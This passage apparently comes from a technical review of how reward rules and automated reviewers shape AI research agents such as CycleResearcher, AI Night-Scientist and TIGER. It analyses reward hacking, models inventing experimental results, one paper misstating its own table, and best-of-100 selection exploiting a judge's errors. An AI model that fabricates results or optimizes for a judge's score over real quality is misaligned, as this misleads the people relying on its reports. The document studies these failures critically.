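All of these results date from 2024. With supervised training alone, the 12-billion-parameter model's papers received an average rating of 5.12 from CycleReviewer, and reinforcement learning raised it to 5.36. A single round of preference training reached 5.21, so the later rounds accounted for more than half of the gain. Preprints averaged 5.24, so the model went from just below them to just above them. The share of the model's papers that CycleReviewer would accept rose from 29.80% to 35.14%, though the CycleResearcher paper elsewhere gives 31.07% for the fully trained model.

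The other baseline in the table, AI Scientist, runs the whole research process by prompting commercial models, without training them. The ten papers that Weng and colleagues graded came from its first version. Its developer, Sakana AI, later reported that a paper by the second version received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems.

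Weng and colleagues report criterion scores only for the trained models, and they compare results with and without reinforcement learning only on the overall rating and the acceptance rate. The gain of 0.24 could therefore have come from better experimental designs, clearer writing, bolder claims, or a large rise on one criterion that hid a fall on another. The judge's reviews all include criterion scores, so comparing these before and after training would have taken almost no extra work. Human grades of papers from before and after training would have been better still, because they would not have relied on the judge's scores.

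Li and colleagues got a slightly larger gain by changing only the emphasis, so a gain of this size does not require better science. But they used different judges, so their result doesn't show that CycleResearcher improved its rhetoric.

Truncation also limited which parts of a paper the policy could learn to improve. During reinforcement learning, CycleResearcher cut texts off after 18,000 tokens for the smallest model and 10,000 for the other two. The texts the policy had first learned to write from averaged 28,000 tokens. If its own papers were about as long, the updates applied mostly to earlier sections, such as the introduction and the method, even though the rating covered the whole paper. A weak analysis at the end could then lower a paper's rating, but training would not make such an analysis less likely.

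### Soundness scores for invented results

CycleResearcher ran no experiments during training. To save time, Weng and colleagues had the model make up its results, and they say so prominently. They present the model as a planner and writer that would work with people or other programs to carry out the experiments.

Because the results in CycleResearcher's papers were invented, a higher soundness score may not mean sounder research. A scientist can make a paper sounder by adding a control, running more trials or dropping a claim that the data do not support. CycleResearcher could describe a control and invent its result as easily as it could write any other paragraph. Training could reward it for planning better experiments, which is a real skill, and also for inventing more convincing numbers, and a judge that sees only the text cannot distinguish the two. CycleReviewer gave the 12-billion-parameter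 model's papers an average soundness of 2.71, compared with 2.70 for preprints by human researchers.

Even a reward that consisted entirely of the soundness score would have favoured plausible fabrication, so the aggregation rule did not cause this problem. According to Liu and colleagues, auditors who saw only the manuscript detected problems in AI-generated research with 53.7% accuracy, while those who also had the files from the research process reached 81.5%. This difference supports using judges that also see logs and code.

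An agent that invents its results can always pick numbers that fit the story, so it also gets no practice in reporting results it didn't choose. Weng and colleagues include one paper with real experiments. CycleResearcher planned a study of how neural networks generalize, another AI system wrote and ran the code, and CycleResearcher wrote up the outcome. It wrote that weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's parameters small, improved accuracy on validation data, but the paper's own table shows accuracy falling from 0.0151 to 0.0046. One example cannot show how often this happens or whether reinforcement learning made it worse, but a judge could have caught this mistake from the paper alone.

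Better text-only judges do catch more problems. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on another AI research system, used a newer automated reviewer called ScholarPeer to grade papers from several systems. It reports that every system scored highest on clarity, at 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4, and lowest on soundness, at 1.1 to 2.3. The problems ScholarPeer flagged most often were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that measured only a stand-in for the real goal. CycleReviewer, by contrast, gave the smallest CycleResearcher model nearly identical scores for soundness and presentation. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports that the newer reviewer was better than the 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer at finding data leakage and omitted prior work, although a language model both judged and summarized that comparison. A judge of this kind would penalize a missing baseline but would still have trouble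 detecting one that the agent had made up.

### The best of 100 papers

Weng and colleagues also used rejection sampling, in which they had the 12-billion-parameter model write many papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer rated highest. This leaves the model unchanged but, like training, selects for whatever CycleReviewer rates highly. Choosing from 100 papers raised the average rating from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to accepted conference papers.

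Three natural language processing researchers then graded papers selected this way. Each graded ten papers by CycleResearcher and ten by AI Scientist, without knowing which system had written each one.

| Grader and papers | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Experts, AI Scientist | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
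| CycleReviewer, CycleResearcher, best of 100 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 7.02 |
| CycleReviewer, AI Scientist | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 | 4.31 |

CycleReviewer rated the selected papers above typical accepted papers, but the experts rated them below the average ICLR 2024 submission, which had received 5.5 from its reviewers. Some of the 2.2-point gap between CycleReviewer and the experts could come from the experts being stricter, since they also rated the AI Scientist papers 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did. If that difference reflects their general strictness, about 1.5 points remain unexplained.

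Selection could produce a gap like this without deliberate exploitation. The judge's rating reflects both a paper's quality and the judge's error, so the top paper out of 100 is likely to have both high quality and a large error in its favour. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a rise of 1.66 points implies a standard deviation of 0.66. Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.34 between the ratings of the 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer and those of human reviewers for ICLR 2024 papers. If the same correlation held here, and human ratings of the agent's papers had the same standard deviation as the judge's, selection would raise the human rating by only about 0.56 points, and the other two-thirds of the apparent improvement would be error.

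The errors may be larger for some criteria than for others. On ICLR 2024 papers, the same judge's scores agreed with human scores more closely for presentation (rank correlation 0.34) than for soundness (0.23) or contribution (0.24). The same pattern appeared more weakly for ICLR 2025. Selecting on such a judge's ratings would tend to improve presentation more reliably than soundness.

The comparison between 7.02 and 4.8 has serious limits. The experts graded no unselected CycleResearcher papers, so the effect of selection on human ratings is unknown. The sample is small, and the three experts may use the ten-point scale differently from the ICLR reviewers whom the judge imitates. The team also corrected formatting by hand before the grading. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of six AI research systems, found that CycleResearcher's papers needed the most manual correction, so the presentation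 score of 2.8 may be higher than the raw output would have received. The experts preferred CycleResearcher to AI Scientist on every criterion, and nothing in the results suggests that the selected papers were worse than unselected ones.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) offers more direct evidence that the highest-rated paper can be the wrong choice. The team generated several papers extending the same existing method, and one member picked the best after reading the papers and checking the code. An automated reviewer gave that paper a 6 and two others 6.25 and 6.50. The researchers examined the two higher-rated papers and found more invented numbers and claims in them.

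By the same arithmetic as before, choosing the better of two papers would raise the judge's rating by about 0.37 points, which is more than CycleResearcher gained from reinforcement learning. Its training therefore optimized fairly weakly against the judge. If the trained model shows no obvious exploitation of the judge, that is only weak evidence that a longer run wouldn't produce it.

### A second judge from the same conference

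To check whether the policy had learned to exploit CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues trained a second judge on the 782 papers they had held out from the first and had it rate the trained policy's papers. The second judge gave an average rating of 5.29, compared with CycleReviewer's 5.36, and the acceptance rate fell from 31.07% to 28.65%. They describe the drop in the average as 0.14, but by their own figures it is 0.07. The average rating from the harshest simulated reviewer did fall by 0.14, from 3.52 to 3.38. They conclude that the policy learned genuine research skills instead of exploiting its judge, but say the small decline deserves further study.

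The test can rule out only one kind of exploitation. Write judge $j$'s rating of a paper as

$$s_j = q + b + e_j$$

where $q$ is the paper's quality, $b$ is an error that both judges make, and $e_j$ is an error peculiar to judge $j$. Training against the first judge can raise the rating through any of the three terms. The second judge's rating doesn't include $e_1$, so a large drop would have shown that the policy had exploited the first judge's peculiarities. A small drop suggests that it hadn't, but leaves open whether the gain came from $q$ or from $b$.

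A large $b$ is likely. Both judges started from Mistral-Large-2 and were trained on reviews from the same conference and year, so they could easily favor the same phrases or a standard set of ablations. Neither could check whether an experiment had been run. Using separate sets of papers prevents both judges from memorizing the same reviews, but it doesn't prevent them from learning habits common to all the reviews.

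A more basic gap is that the second judge did not rate the model from before reinforcement learning, so its 5.29 for the trained policy doesn't show how much the model improved. The whole gain would have carried over if the second judge had given the earlier model 5.05, but most of it would have disappeared if the rating had been 5.25. Having the second judge rate the papers chosen from 100 would have been a harder test, because selection had exploited the first judge's errors far more than training had.

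CycleResearcher does somewhat less well under a less closely related judge. Miyai and colleagues used DeepReviewer, the model from the *DeepReview* project, which was also trained on ICLR reviews but has a different base model. It gave six public papers by the 12-billion-parameter CycleResearcher an average of 3.92, with 2.25 for soundness and presentation and 2.04 for contribution. It also gave low scores to other AI-written papers, including an average of 3.30 for ten by the first AI Scientist. CycleResearcher's lead over the AI Scientist was therefore 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 under CycleReviewer. Public papers are not a random sample of a system's output, so the difference may have causes other than exploitation.

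To counter exploitation, Weng and colleagues propose updating the judge together with the policy. As with fitted weights, this could help if the updates include new human reviews of the policy's latest papers. A judge trained only on its own earlier ratings would have no new information for correcting its errors.

### Training reviewers instead of authors

Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to improve the reviewer. Of the four systems that the survey by Wu and colleagues lists under reinforcement learning, only CycleResearcher trains a model to write papers, while the other three train models to write reviews. The newer *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards a reviewing agent for giving a paper a rating close to the human average, completing the review, examining technical detail and tying its criticism to specific passages.

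Developers of research agents still use automated reviews, but often without training on them. Miyai and colleagues' system revises a draft in response to AI reviewers' comments, a step for which they cite CycleResearcher as the precedent. Their system uses the written criticism, which can point to a missing detail or an unclear method, whereas CycleResearcher's training used only the average rating.

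## AI Night-Scientist: an equal-weight average of three criteria

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average of three criterion scores as its reward. This makes the exchange rates between criteria explicit, whereas CycleResearcher's were hidden inside its judge. The paper's agent, AI Night-Scientist, writes proposals for research that would take several years. Its name refers to a distinction between day science, which tests hypotheses, and night science, the looser exploration that produces them.

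### From a grant title to a reward

The agent starts with the title of a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and takes up to five actions. It can search for papers, simulate a debate with experts, or challenge a common assumption. For each of these, it chooses how far to stray from the obvious, from level 1 to level 5. For example, a level-1 search uses terms from the title, while a level-5 search looks in distant fields. The agent can also write or revise the proposal, or stop.

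The policies were two Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the training set had 4,414 titles. For each title, the policy wrote eight proposals, GPT-4.1 judged them, and GRPO compared their rewards. Early in training, the software replaced many of the agent's actions with random ones so that the policy would learn what unusual actions could achieve.

A proposal has several phases, each with a central idea and an experimental plan. The judge scores each idea from 1 to 5 for precedence and for relevance to the title, and scores each plan for feasibility. A high precedence score, despite its name, means that the idea is far from prior work. When scoring precedence and feasibility, the judge also sees a related paper. The judge doesn't score soundness because a proposal has no results yet, and feasibility is the closest of the three criteria to soundness.

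For a proposal with $m$ phases, let $P_i$, $F_i$ and $R_i$ be the precedence, feasibility and relevance scores of phase $i$. The reward is

$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m P_i \;+\; \min_i F_i \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i\right)$$

Kargupta and colleagues use the minimum for feasibility because one phase that nobody can carry out may sink the whole project.

### One proposal through the formula

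Suppose the agent writes a proposal with these scores:

| | Precedence | Relevance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Phase 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Whole proposal | 4 (mean) | 4 (mean) | 1 (minimum) |

The reward is 3.0. If feasibility were also a mean, it would be 3 and the reward would be 3.67, so two workable plans would largely make up for an impossible one. Using the minimum prevents this and gives the agent a reason to improve the weakest plan. Raising the third plan from 1 to 4 adds a full point to the reward, compared with a third of a point under a mean, while raising the first plan from 4 to 5 adds nothing.

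The outer average is still compensatory, meaning a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. A bold proposal with a precedence of 5, a relevance of 4 and a feasibility of 1 gets 3.33, even though a feasibility of 1 means "not feasible" on the judge's scale. A modest proposal with a precedence of 2 and a 4 on the other two criteria gets the same reward, and the bold one would score higher with one more point of relevance.

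The agent can also raise the minimum by deleting the third phase, which is easier than fixing its plan and earns a higher reward (4.33 rather than 4.0). More generally, every extra phase adds another chance of a low score. If each plan has an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 2, the expected minimum is 3.6 for one phase and about 2.8 for four. By this reasoning, training favours proposals with fewer phases, which may or may not be what a funder wants.

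Some compensation also happens within the feasibility score. The judge is prompted to consider practicality, resources, complexity, ethics and specificity together, and to penalize vague ideas. An agent could make up for an impractical plan by describing it in great detail, and taking the minimum over plans would not prevent this.

### Citation impact, originality and diversity

NSF doesn't publish the proposals it funds, so the team had GPT-5.1 reconstruct a plausible one for each test grant from the abstract, the outcome report and papers by the same investigators. SciJudge, a model trained to predict which of two papers will receive more citations, compared the agent's proposal with the reconstruction. GPT-5.1 also compared the two for originality, using the closest existing paper to each. The first two columns below show how often the agent's proposal won. The last two show how evenly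 the proposals covered seven kinds of research idea and seven kinds of contribution, where 1 means perfectly even.

| System | Citation impact | Originality | Kinds of idea | Kinds of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.46% | 2.53% | 0.738 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 3.90% | 12.18% | 0.785 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without creativity levels | 24.94% | 46.60% | 0.888 | 0.390 |
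| AI Night-Scientist, 8 billion | 29.89% | 56.32% | 0.943 | 0.425 |
| The same, with a process reward | 26.20% | 61.61% | 0.853 | 0.362 |

The 14-billion-parameter version did better still, winning 33.18% of comparisons on citation impact and 68.68% on originality. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on the reward. Without training, Qwen3-8B with the same actions and creativity levels won 1.89% on citation impact and 4.25% on originality. With training but without the levels, it came within 5 percentage points of the full system on citation impact and within 10 on originality.

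Models other than the training judge graded the final proposals, which makes this a better test than CycleResearcher's second judge. However, the originality test measures almost the same thing as the precedence score, so a high result shows mainly that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for. Two researchers also compared a small set of proposals. They agreed with SciJudge about 77% of the time and with GPT-5.1 about 72%.

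The process reward in the last row scores the agent's intermediate actions. Half of each action's score measures exploration, or how much the action differs from earlier ones. The other half measures its contribution to the final proposal's precedence, feasibility and overall quality, in equal parts. The team then averaged the process reward with $R_{\text{out}}$. The combined reward has nominal weights of 1/4 each for exploration, precedence and feasibility, 1/6 for relevance and 1/12 for overall quality. Compared with $R_{\text{out}}$ alone, the weight on novelty (exploration and precedence together) rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the weight on feasibility falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

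Originality rose and predicted impact fell, as expected from these weights, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both. The loss of diversity is clearer because neither pair of intervals overlaps. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test proposals, so another training run could give different results.

### The missing feasibility scores

The reward allows an agent to trade feasibility for novelty, but the published results cannot show whether this agent did. The main tables and appendices give no feasibility scores for any model, before or after training. Among the other evaluations, SciJudge reads only a title and an abstract, so a hopeless experimental plan would not affect its verdict, and the originality judge and the two researchers were not asked about feasibility. Yet, as with CycleResearcher, the training judge had already produced the scores needed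 for a comparison.

The error analysis covers a single grant title about using AI to turn recorded lectures into interactive presentations. GPT-4.1's proposal was coherent but mostly combined existing techniques. AI Night-Scientist's proposal was for a live session in which an AI agent interrupts the lecture with questions and hints. The team considered this a real rethinking of the problem but found a central mechanism underdeveloped and parts of the plan contrived, such as a control that forces learners through eight playback speeds.

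The version with the process reward had the most original idea, which was to plant errors in a lecture for learners to find. It also included claims of precise benefits that nobody could verify, such as a 3.5 standard deviation improvement in retention, and its citations contradicted one another. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that greater creative deviation can reduce grounding and rigour. One title isn't enough to show how often that happens, but the outer average allows a gain in creativity to offset a loss of grounding and rigour.

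*FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shows a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, though it doesn't train a policy. It generates research ideas, then repeatedly combines, alters and selects them using a single fitness score that aggregates criteria such as novelty and feasibility. On a benchmark of biomedical papers, the evolved ideas scored a tenth higher on novelty than the initial ones (0.825 versus 0.750) but more than a fifth lower on feasibility (0.105 versus 0.136), even though feasibility was part of the fitness score.

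### Why equal weights are not equal influence

Even if a developer really does want novelty and feasibility to matter equally, weights of one third each don't guarantee it. For a weighted sum of criterion scores $s_{ik}$ with weights $w_k$, the GRPO advantage of output $i$ splits into one term per criterion:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{s_{ik}-\bar{s}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

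Here $\bar{s}_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of criterion $k$ within the group, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The second fraction has the same typical size for every criterion, so a criterion's influence on the update is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. If precedence has a standard deviation of 1.0 within the group and feasibility has one of 0.2, equal weights give precedence five times as much influence, and feasibility would need five times the weight of precedence to match it.

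Correlation between the criteria can strengthen or even reverse this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, for an unweighted sum and a large group, the correlation between a criterion and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(s_k,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(s_k,s_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_r}$$

With only precedence and feasibility in the sum, and spreads of 1.0 and 0.2, the formula gives:

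| Correlation between precedence and feasibility | Precedence and advantage | Feasibility and advantage |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | −0.33 |

In the last row, training reinforces proposals that are less feasible on average, even though feasibility has the same positive weight as precedence. This happens whenever the correlation is below −0.2. A negative correlation is plausible for research proposals because an idea far from prior work has fewer established methods to rely on.

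AI Night-Scientist's inner minimum partly works against this. If the scores of four phases are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is 0.50 for their mean and 0.70 for their minimum. Taking the minimum would give feasibility 1.4 times the influence of each of the other two criteria. But the actual spreads depend on the judge and on what the policy writes, and they change during training.

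Ichihara and colleagues observed such an imbalance when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. Their reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. Training with GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

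The four invented papers show the same effect with three criteria:

| | Soundness, presentation, contribution | Equal-weight average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | −0.58 |
| Paper 2 | 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 | −0.58 |
| Paper 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3.00 | −0.58 |
| Paper 4 | 2, 4, 4 | 3.33 | +1.73 |

The equal-weight average ranks Paper 4 first despite its weak evidence, and the solid paper, the unsound paper and the rigorous paper tie for last. Soundness has the widest spread of the three criteria, but it is negatively correlated with both of the others, and its correlation with the advantage is −0.26. Giving soundness more weight would help. Paper 3 ranks first once that weight exceeds one half, but no fixed weights put Paper 1 first.

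### Normalizing each criterion before summing

A developer can remove the effect of unequal spreads by normalizing each criterion separately. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean for that criterion, divides by the group's standard deviation for it, and only then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{ik}-\bar{s}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

With equal weights and uncorrelated criteria, every criterion then has the same correlation with the advantage. In the translation experiment, this change kept the Llama model's accuracy at 0.66 and its readability at 0.69, and the separate judge preferred its output to the original model's 68.8% of the time. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, helped less, and the judge preferred that version's output 42.6% of the time. That variant leaves the criteria on their original scales, so the criterion with the widest spread still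 dominates the advantage.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each criterion separately, then rescale the advantages across the whole batch. They do this because they are concerned that GRPO erases differences between outputs. Suppose two outputs are graded on two pass-or-fail criteria, and one output fails both. Under GRPO, the other output gets the same advantage whether it passes one criterion or both. With separate normalization, passing both gives it twice the advantage of passing one. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with their method, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 76.3% and 80.7%, respectively. *Two is better than one* (2026) also compares a plain sum of rewards with separate normalization, using a small model and two rewards. Accuracy peaked early and then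 declined under the plain sum, but stayed at its peak with separate normalization.

An easy criterion stays easy after normalization, though. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct mathematical answers and for the much easier goal of staying under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, with or without normalization. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They got better control by giving the length reward only for correct answers, which makes correctness a gate. For an agent that writes papers, presentation may be the easy criterion, and moderately lowering its weight might have just as little effect.

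Normalizing each criterion also extends GRPO's noise problem to individual criteria. If eight proposals are equally feasible and the judge's scores differ only because of random error, those errors affect the policy as strongly as real differences in precedence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the same reasoning applies to a single criterion, reducing its standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.2 with the noise unchanged multiplies that bound by 25.

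A small difference between the criteria's average signals can also be worth keeping. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward gain as how much higher a judge scores outputs that truly satisfy a criterion than outputs that don't. When correct labels were used to rescale all criteria to the same gain, the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain often means that the judge can't assess the criterion well, and dividing by that gain to rescale the criterion enlarges the judge's errors.

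Applied to the four invented papers, normalization makes matters worse:

| | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | +0.45 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.85 |
| Paper 2 | −1.34 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.56 |
| Paper 3 | +1.34 | −1.00 | −1.51 | −1.17 |
| Paper 4 | −0.45 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.46 |

The order is now 4, 2, 1, 3, so training would reinforce the unsound Paper 2 along with Paper 4. The presentation scores are all 3s and 4s, so dividing by their small spread turns a one-point difference into two standard deviations. Soundness ranges from 1 to 4, so dividing by its larger spread shrinks the differences that matter most here.

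Failed training runs support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons with logs, records four attempts at normalizing each reward separately. None beat a baseline that used a single gated reward. The book attributes this to a diluted correctness signal, but one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so normalization may not be the only cause.

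*CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects the size of the update for correlations between rewards. But when the correction is added to the method in *GDPO*, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between criteria.

### Comparisons that change only the rule

AI Night-Scientist and its developers' trained baselines all used the same outer average, so their results can't show how another rule would have performed. Experiments that hold the criteria, policy and judge fixed provide better evidence. These experiments use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula computes a weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score.

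*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two rules mainly on medical advice, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. It measures coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A third rule keeps the wording of the criteria but sorts them into a few groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

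| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Explicit weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit single score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by more than five points while appropriateness fell by half. The policy learned to write answers four times as long, full of easy extras, with the crucial advice buried or missing. Before any training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to test how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit that advice and still score higher by adding one relevant item.

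Changing the weights left appropriateness at 25.3, and halving the length limit left it at 27.1. The two other rules recovered a third or more of the loss with the same criteria, so the aggregation rule was at least partly responsible, but neither came close to the untrained model's score. The groups are still added together, so the policy could still gain by adding material. In a stricter version with only one group, all outputs within about two-thirds of the GRPO groups received the same reward, so those GRPO groups gave no training signal.

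The effect depends on the subject. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine (in a slightly different test), 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, changing the rule alone recovered at most 3.2 points. The science criteria require real derivations, so an answer can't satisfy them by mentioning the right terms. A mere mention can satisfy "discusses limitations" but not "the control rules out the alternative explanation", so the harm from averaging may depend on how a developer words the criteria.

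Fan and colleagues compared the rules on writing tasks, using rubrics of 31 or 32 criteria. They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters three times under each rule, with the same judge throughout. The untrained model scored 43.3 out of 100 on a writing benchmark. Training on the average of the raw criterion scores raised this to 45.8, and converting the scores to probabilities before averaging raised it to 48.5. Their own rule, which reached 52.2, finds a typical low score and a typical high score within each group of outputs and clips scores outside that range. A high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another, but an extreme score can no longer outweigh many moderate ones.

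Clipping would not have helped with the four invented papers, three of which tie because of ordinary scores between 1 and 4. Each of the three criteria still makes up a third of the reward after clipping. Clipping protects against a judge that is wildly overconfident about one criterion, but Paper 4 comes first because its scores on two criteria outweigh its score on the third.

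## TIGER: fixed penalties for weak criteria, and constrained reinforcement learning

TIGER, a system by Gu and colleagues, writes research ideas to suit one researcher's taste. It subtracts a penalty for each weakness, which sounds stricter than averaging because it suggests that a flaw always lowers the score, however good the rest of the idea is. The team trained TIGER for two PhD researchers and for three language models acting as researchers: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five rated the same 2,000 ideas, which answered 400 research requests. For each researcher, the team trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings, then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with those predictions as the reward.

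### A taste score minus seven penalties

The reward for one idea is

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

$s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's prediction of how much the researcher would like the idea. A separate model, the quality judge, assigns the five scores $s_d$, rating faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence in whole numbers from 0 to 4. Faithfulness means the idea describes earlier work accurately and doesn't present expected results as findings. Coherence means the question, method and evaluation fit together. Feasibility includes scientific validity, such as whether the proposed evidence could support or refute the claim, so it is the closest of the five to soundness. An idea in the wrong format loses 2 points. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters, then rises steadily to 2 at 4,000.

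Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language so that promotional wording doesn't raise the taste score. The quality judge is given the original, so wording could still influence the other five scores. The rewriter and the quality judge are copies of Qwen3.8-27B, and all the reward models started from it too, so they may make the same mistakes, like CycleResearcher's two judges.

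### The penalties are weights

Multiplying out the five quality penalties gives

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(s_{\text{faith}}+s_{\text{nov}}+s_{\text{feas}}+s_{\text{sig}}+s_{\text{coh}}\right) - 5 - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

The −5 is the same for every idea, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The taste and quality scores contribute a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on taste and 1/4 on each quality score. Rewarding quality with bonuses of the same size would have produced the same updates. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about correcting a language model's facts through its prompt, also shows that when the penalty coefficients are fixed, the thresholds contribute only a constant and the penalties become part of a single composite reward.

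TIGER's rule is therefore compensatory, and one point on any quality score is worth 0.25 points of taste. For the three language models, taste is the sum of seven predicted scores out of 100, each divided by 100, so it runs from 0 to 7. If a policy starts presenting expected results as results it already has, and its faithfulness score falls from 3 to 1, the policy loses 0.5 points of reward. It recovers them if the seven predicted scores rise by about 7 points each.

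Training did raise the average taste score by amounts of this size: 0.57 for Terra's policy, 1.10 for Gemini's and 1.13 for Haiku's. The last two gains are larger than the maximum penalty on any single quality criterion, so each could have offset a fall in faithfulness from 4 to 0. Gu and colleagues don't report how the quality scores changed, so readers can't tell whether any of them fell.

The relative weight of taste and quality also differs between researchers. The PhD researchers gave each idea one overall rating from −2 to 2, and the team kept each researcher's original scale. Going from the worst rating to the best adds 4 points for a PhD researcher and 7 for a language model, while going from the worst quality scores to the best adds 5 points for both. Quality therefore has more nominal weight relative to taste in the PhD researchers' policies, although its real influence depends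 on how widely the scores vary within a group.

The length penalty has a threshold, so it doesn't act like a fixed weight on length. An idea of 1,500 characters gains nothing from becoming shorter. Each quality penalty, by contrast, reaches zero only at a perfect score, so every point gained on that criterion reduces the penalty by the same amount.

A TIGER-style penalty does little for the four invented papers. Let merit, the mean of presentation and contribution, be the main score, and subtract $(4-S)/4$ for soundness:

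| | Merit | Soundness | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Paper 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Paper 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Paper 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The order is 4, 2, 1, 3. Paper 2 pays the largest penalty and still beats both papers with good evidence.

### Counting novelty more than once

The seven scores that make up a language model's taste are significance, plausibility, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and two for novelty. The model scores novelty once from memory and once using a literature review. The quality judge then gives a third novelty score.

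The quality judge's prompt states that its five scores have equal weight. That is true of the five penalties but not of the whole reward. With every score scaled from 0 to 1, the reward for a language model's policy is a sum of twelve scores: three for novelty, two each for feasibility and significance, and one each for faithfulness, coherence and the remaining criteria. Novelty therefore has a quarter of the nominal weight, three times as much as faithfulness.

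Suppose a policy makes its ideas bolder, so that both taste scores for novelty rise by 20 points out of 100 and the quality judge's novelty score rises by 1. The reward goes up by 0.65. If the feasibility scores fall by the same amounts, the reward goes down by only 0.45, because taste has only one feasibility score. The policy therefore gains 0.20 by trading feasibility for novelty in equal amounts.

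Plausibility and expected effectiveness arguably also measure whether an idea would work. If each also fell by 20 points, the reward would drop by a further 0.40 and the bolder idea would lose. Whether novelty has too much weight therefore depends on which scores tend to fall together. But the two novelty scores in taste measure the same quality with different information, and averaging them before the sum would be an easy correction. Any overweighting of novelty is harder to see in the PhD researchers' judgments, because their single rating doesn't show how much weight they gave it.

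### What the ablations tested

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Gu and colleagues trained three more versions of Terra's policy, each with one part missing. They compared these versions' ideas with the full system's on 76 research requests held out of policy training.

| Missing part | Terra preferred the full system | Terra preferred the reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge (all five penalties) | 69 | 7 |
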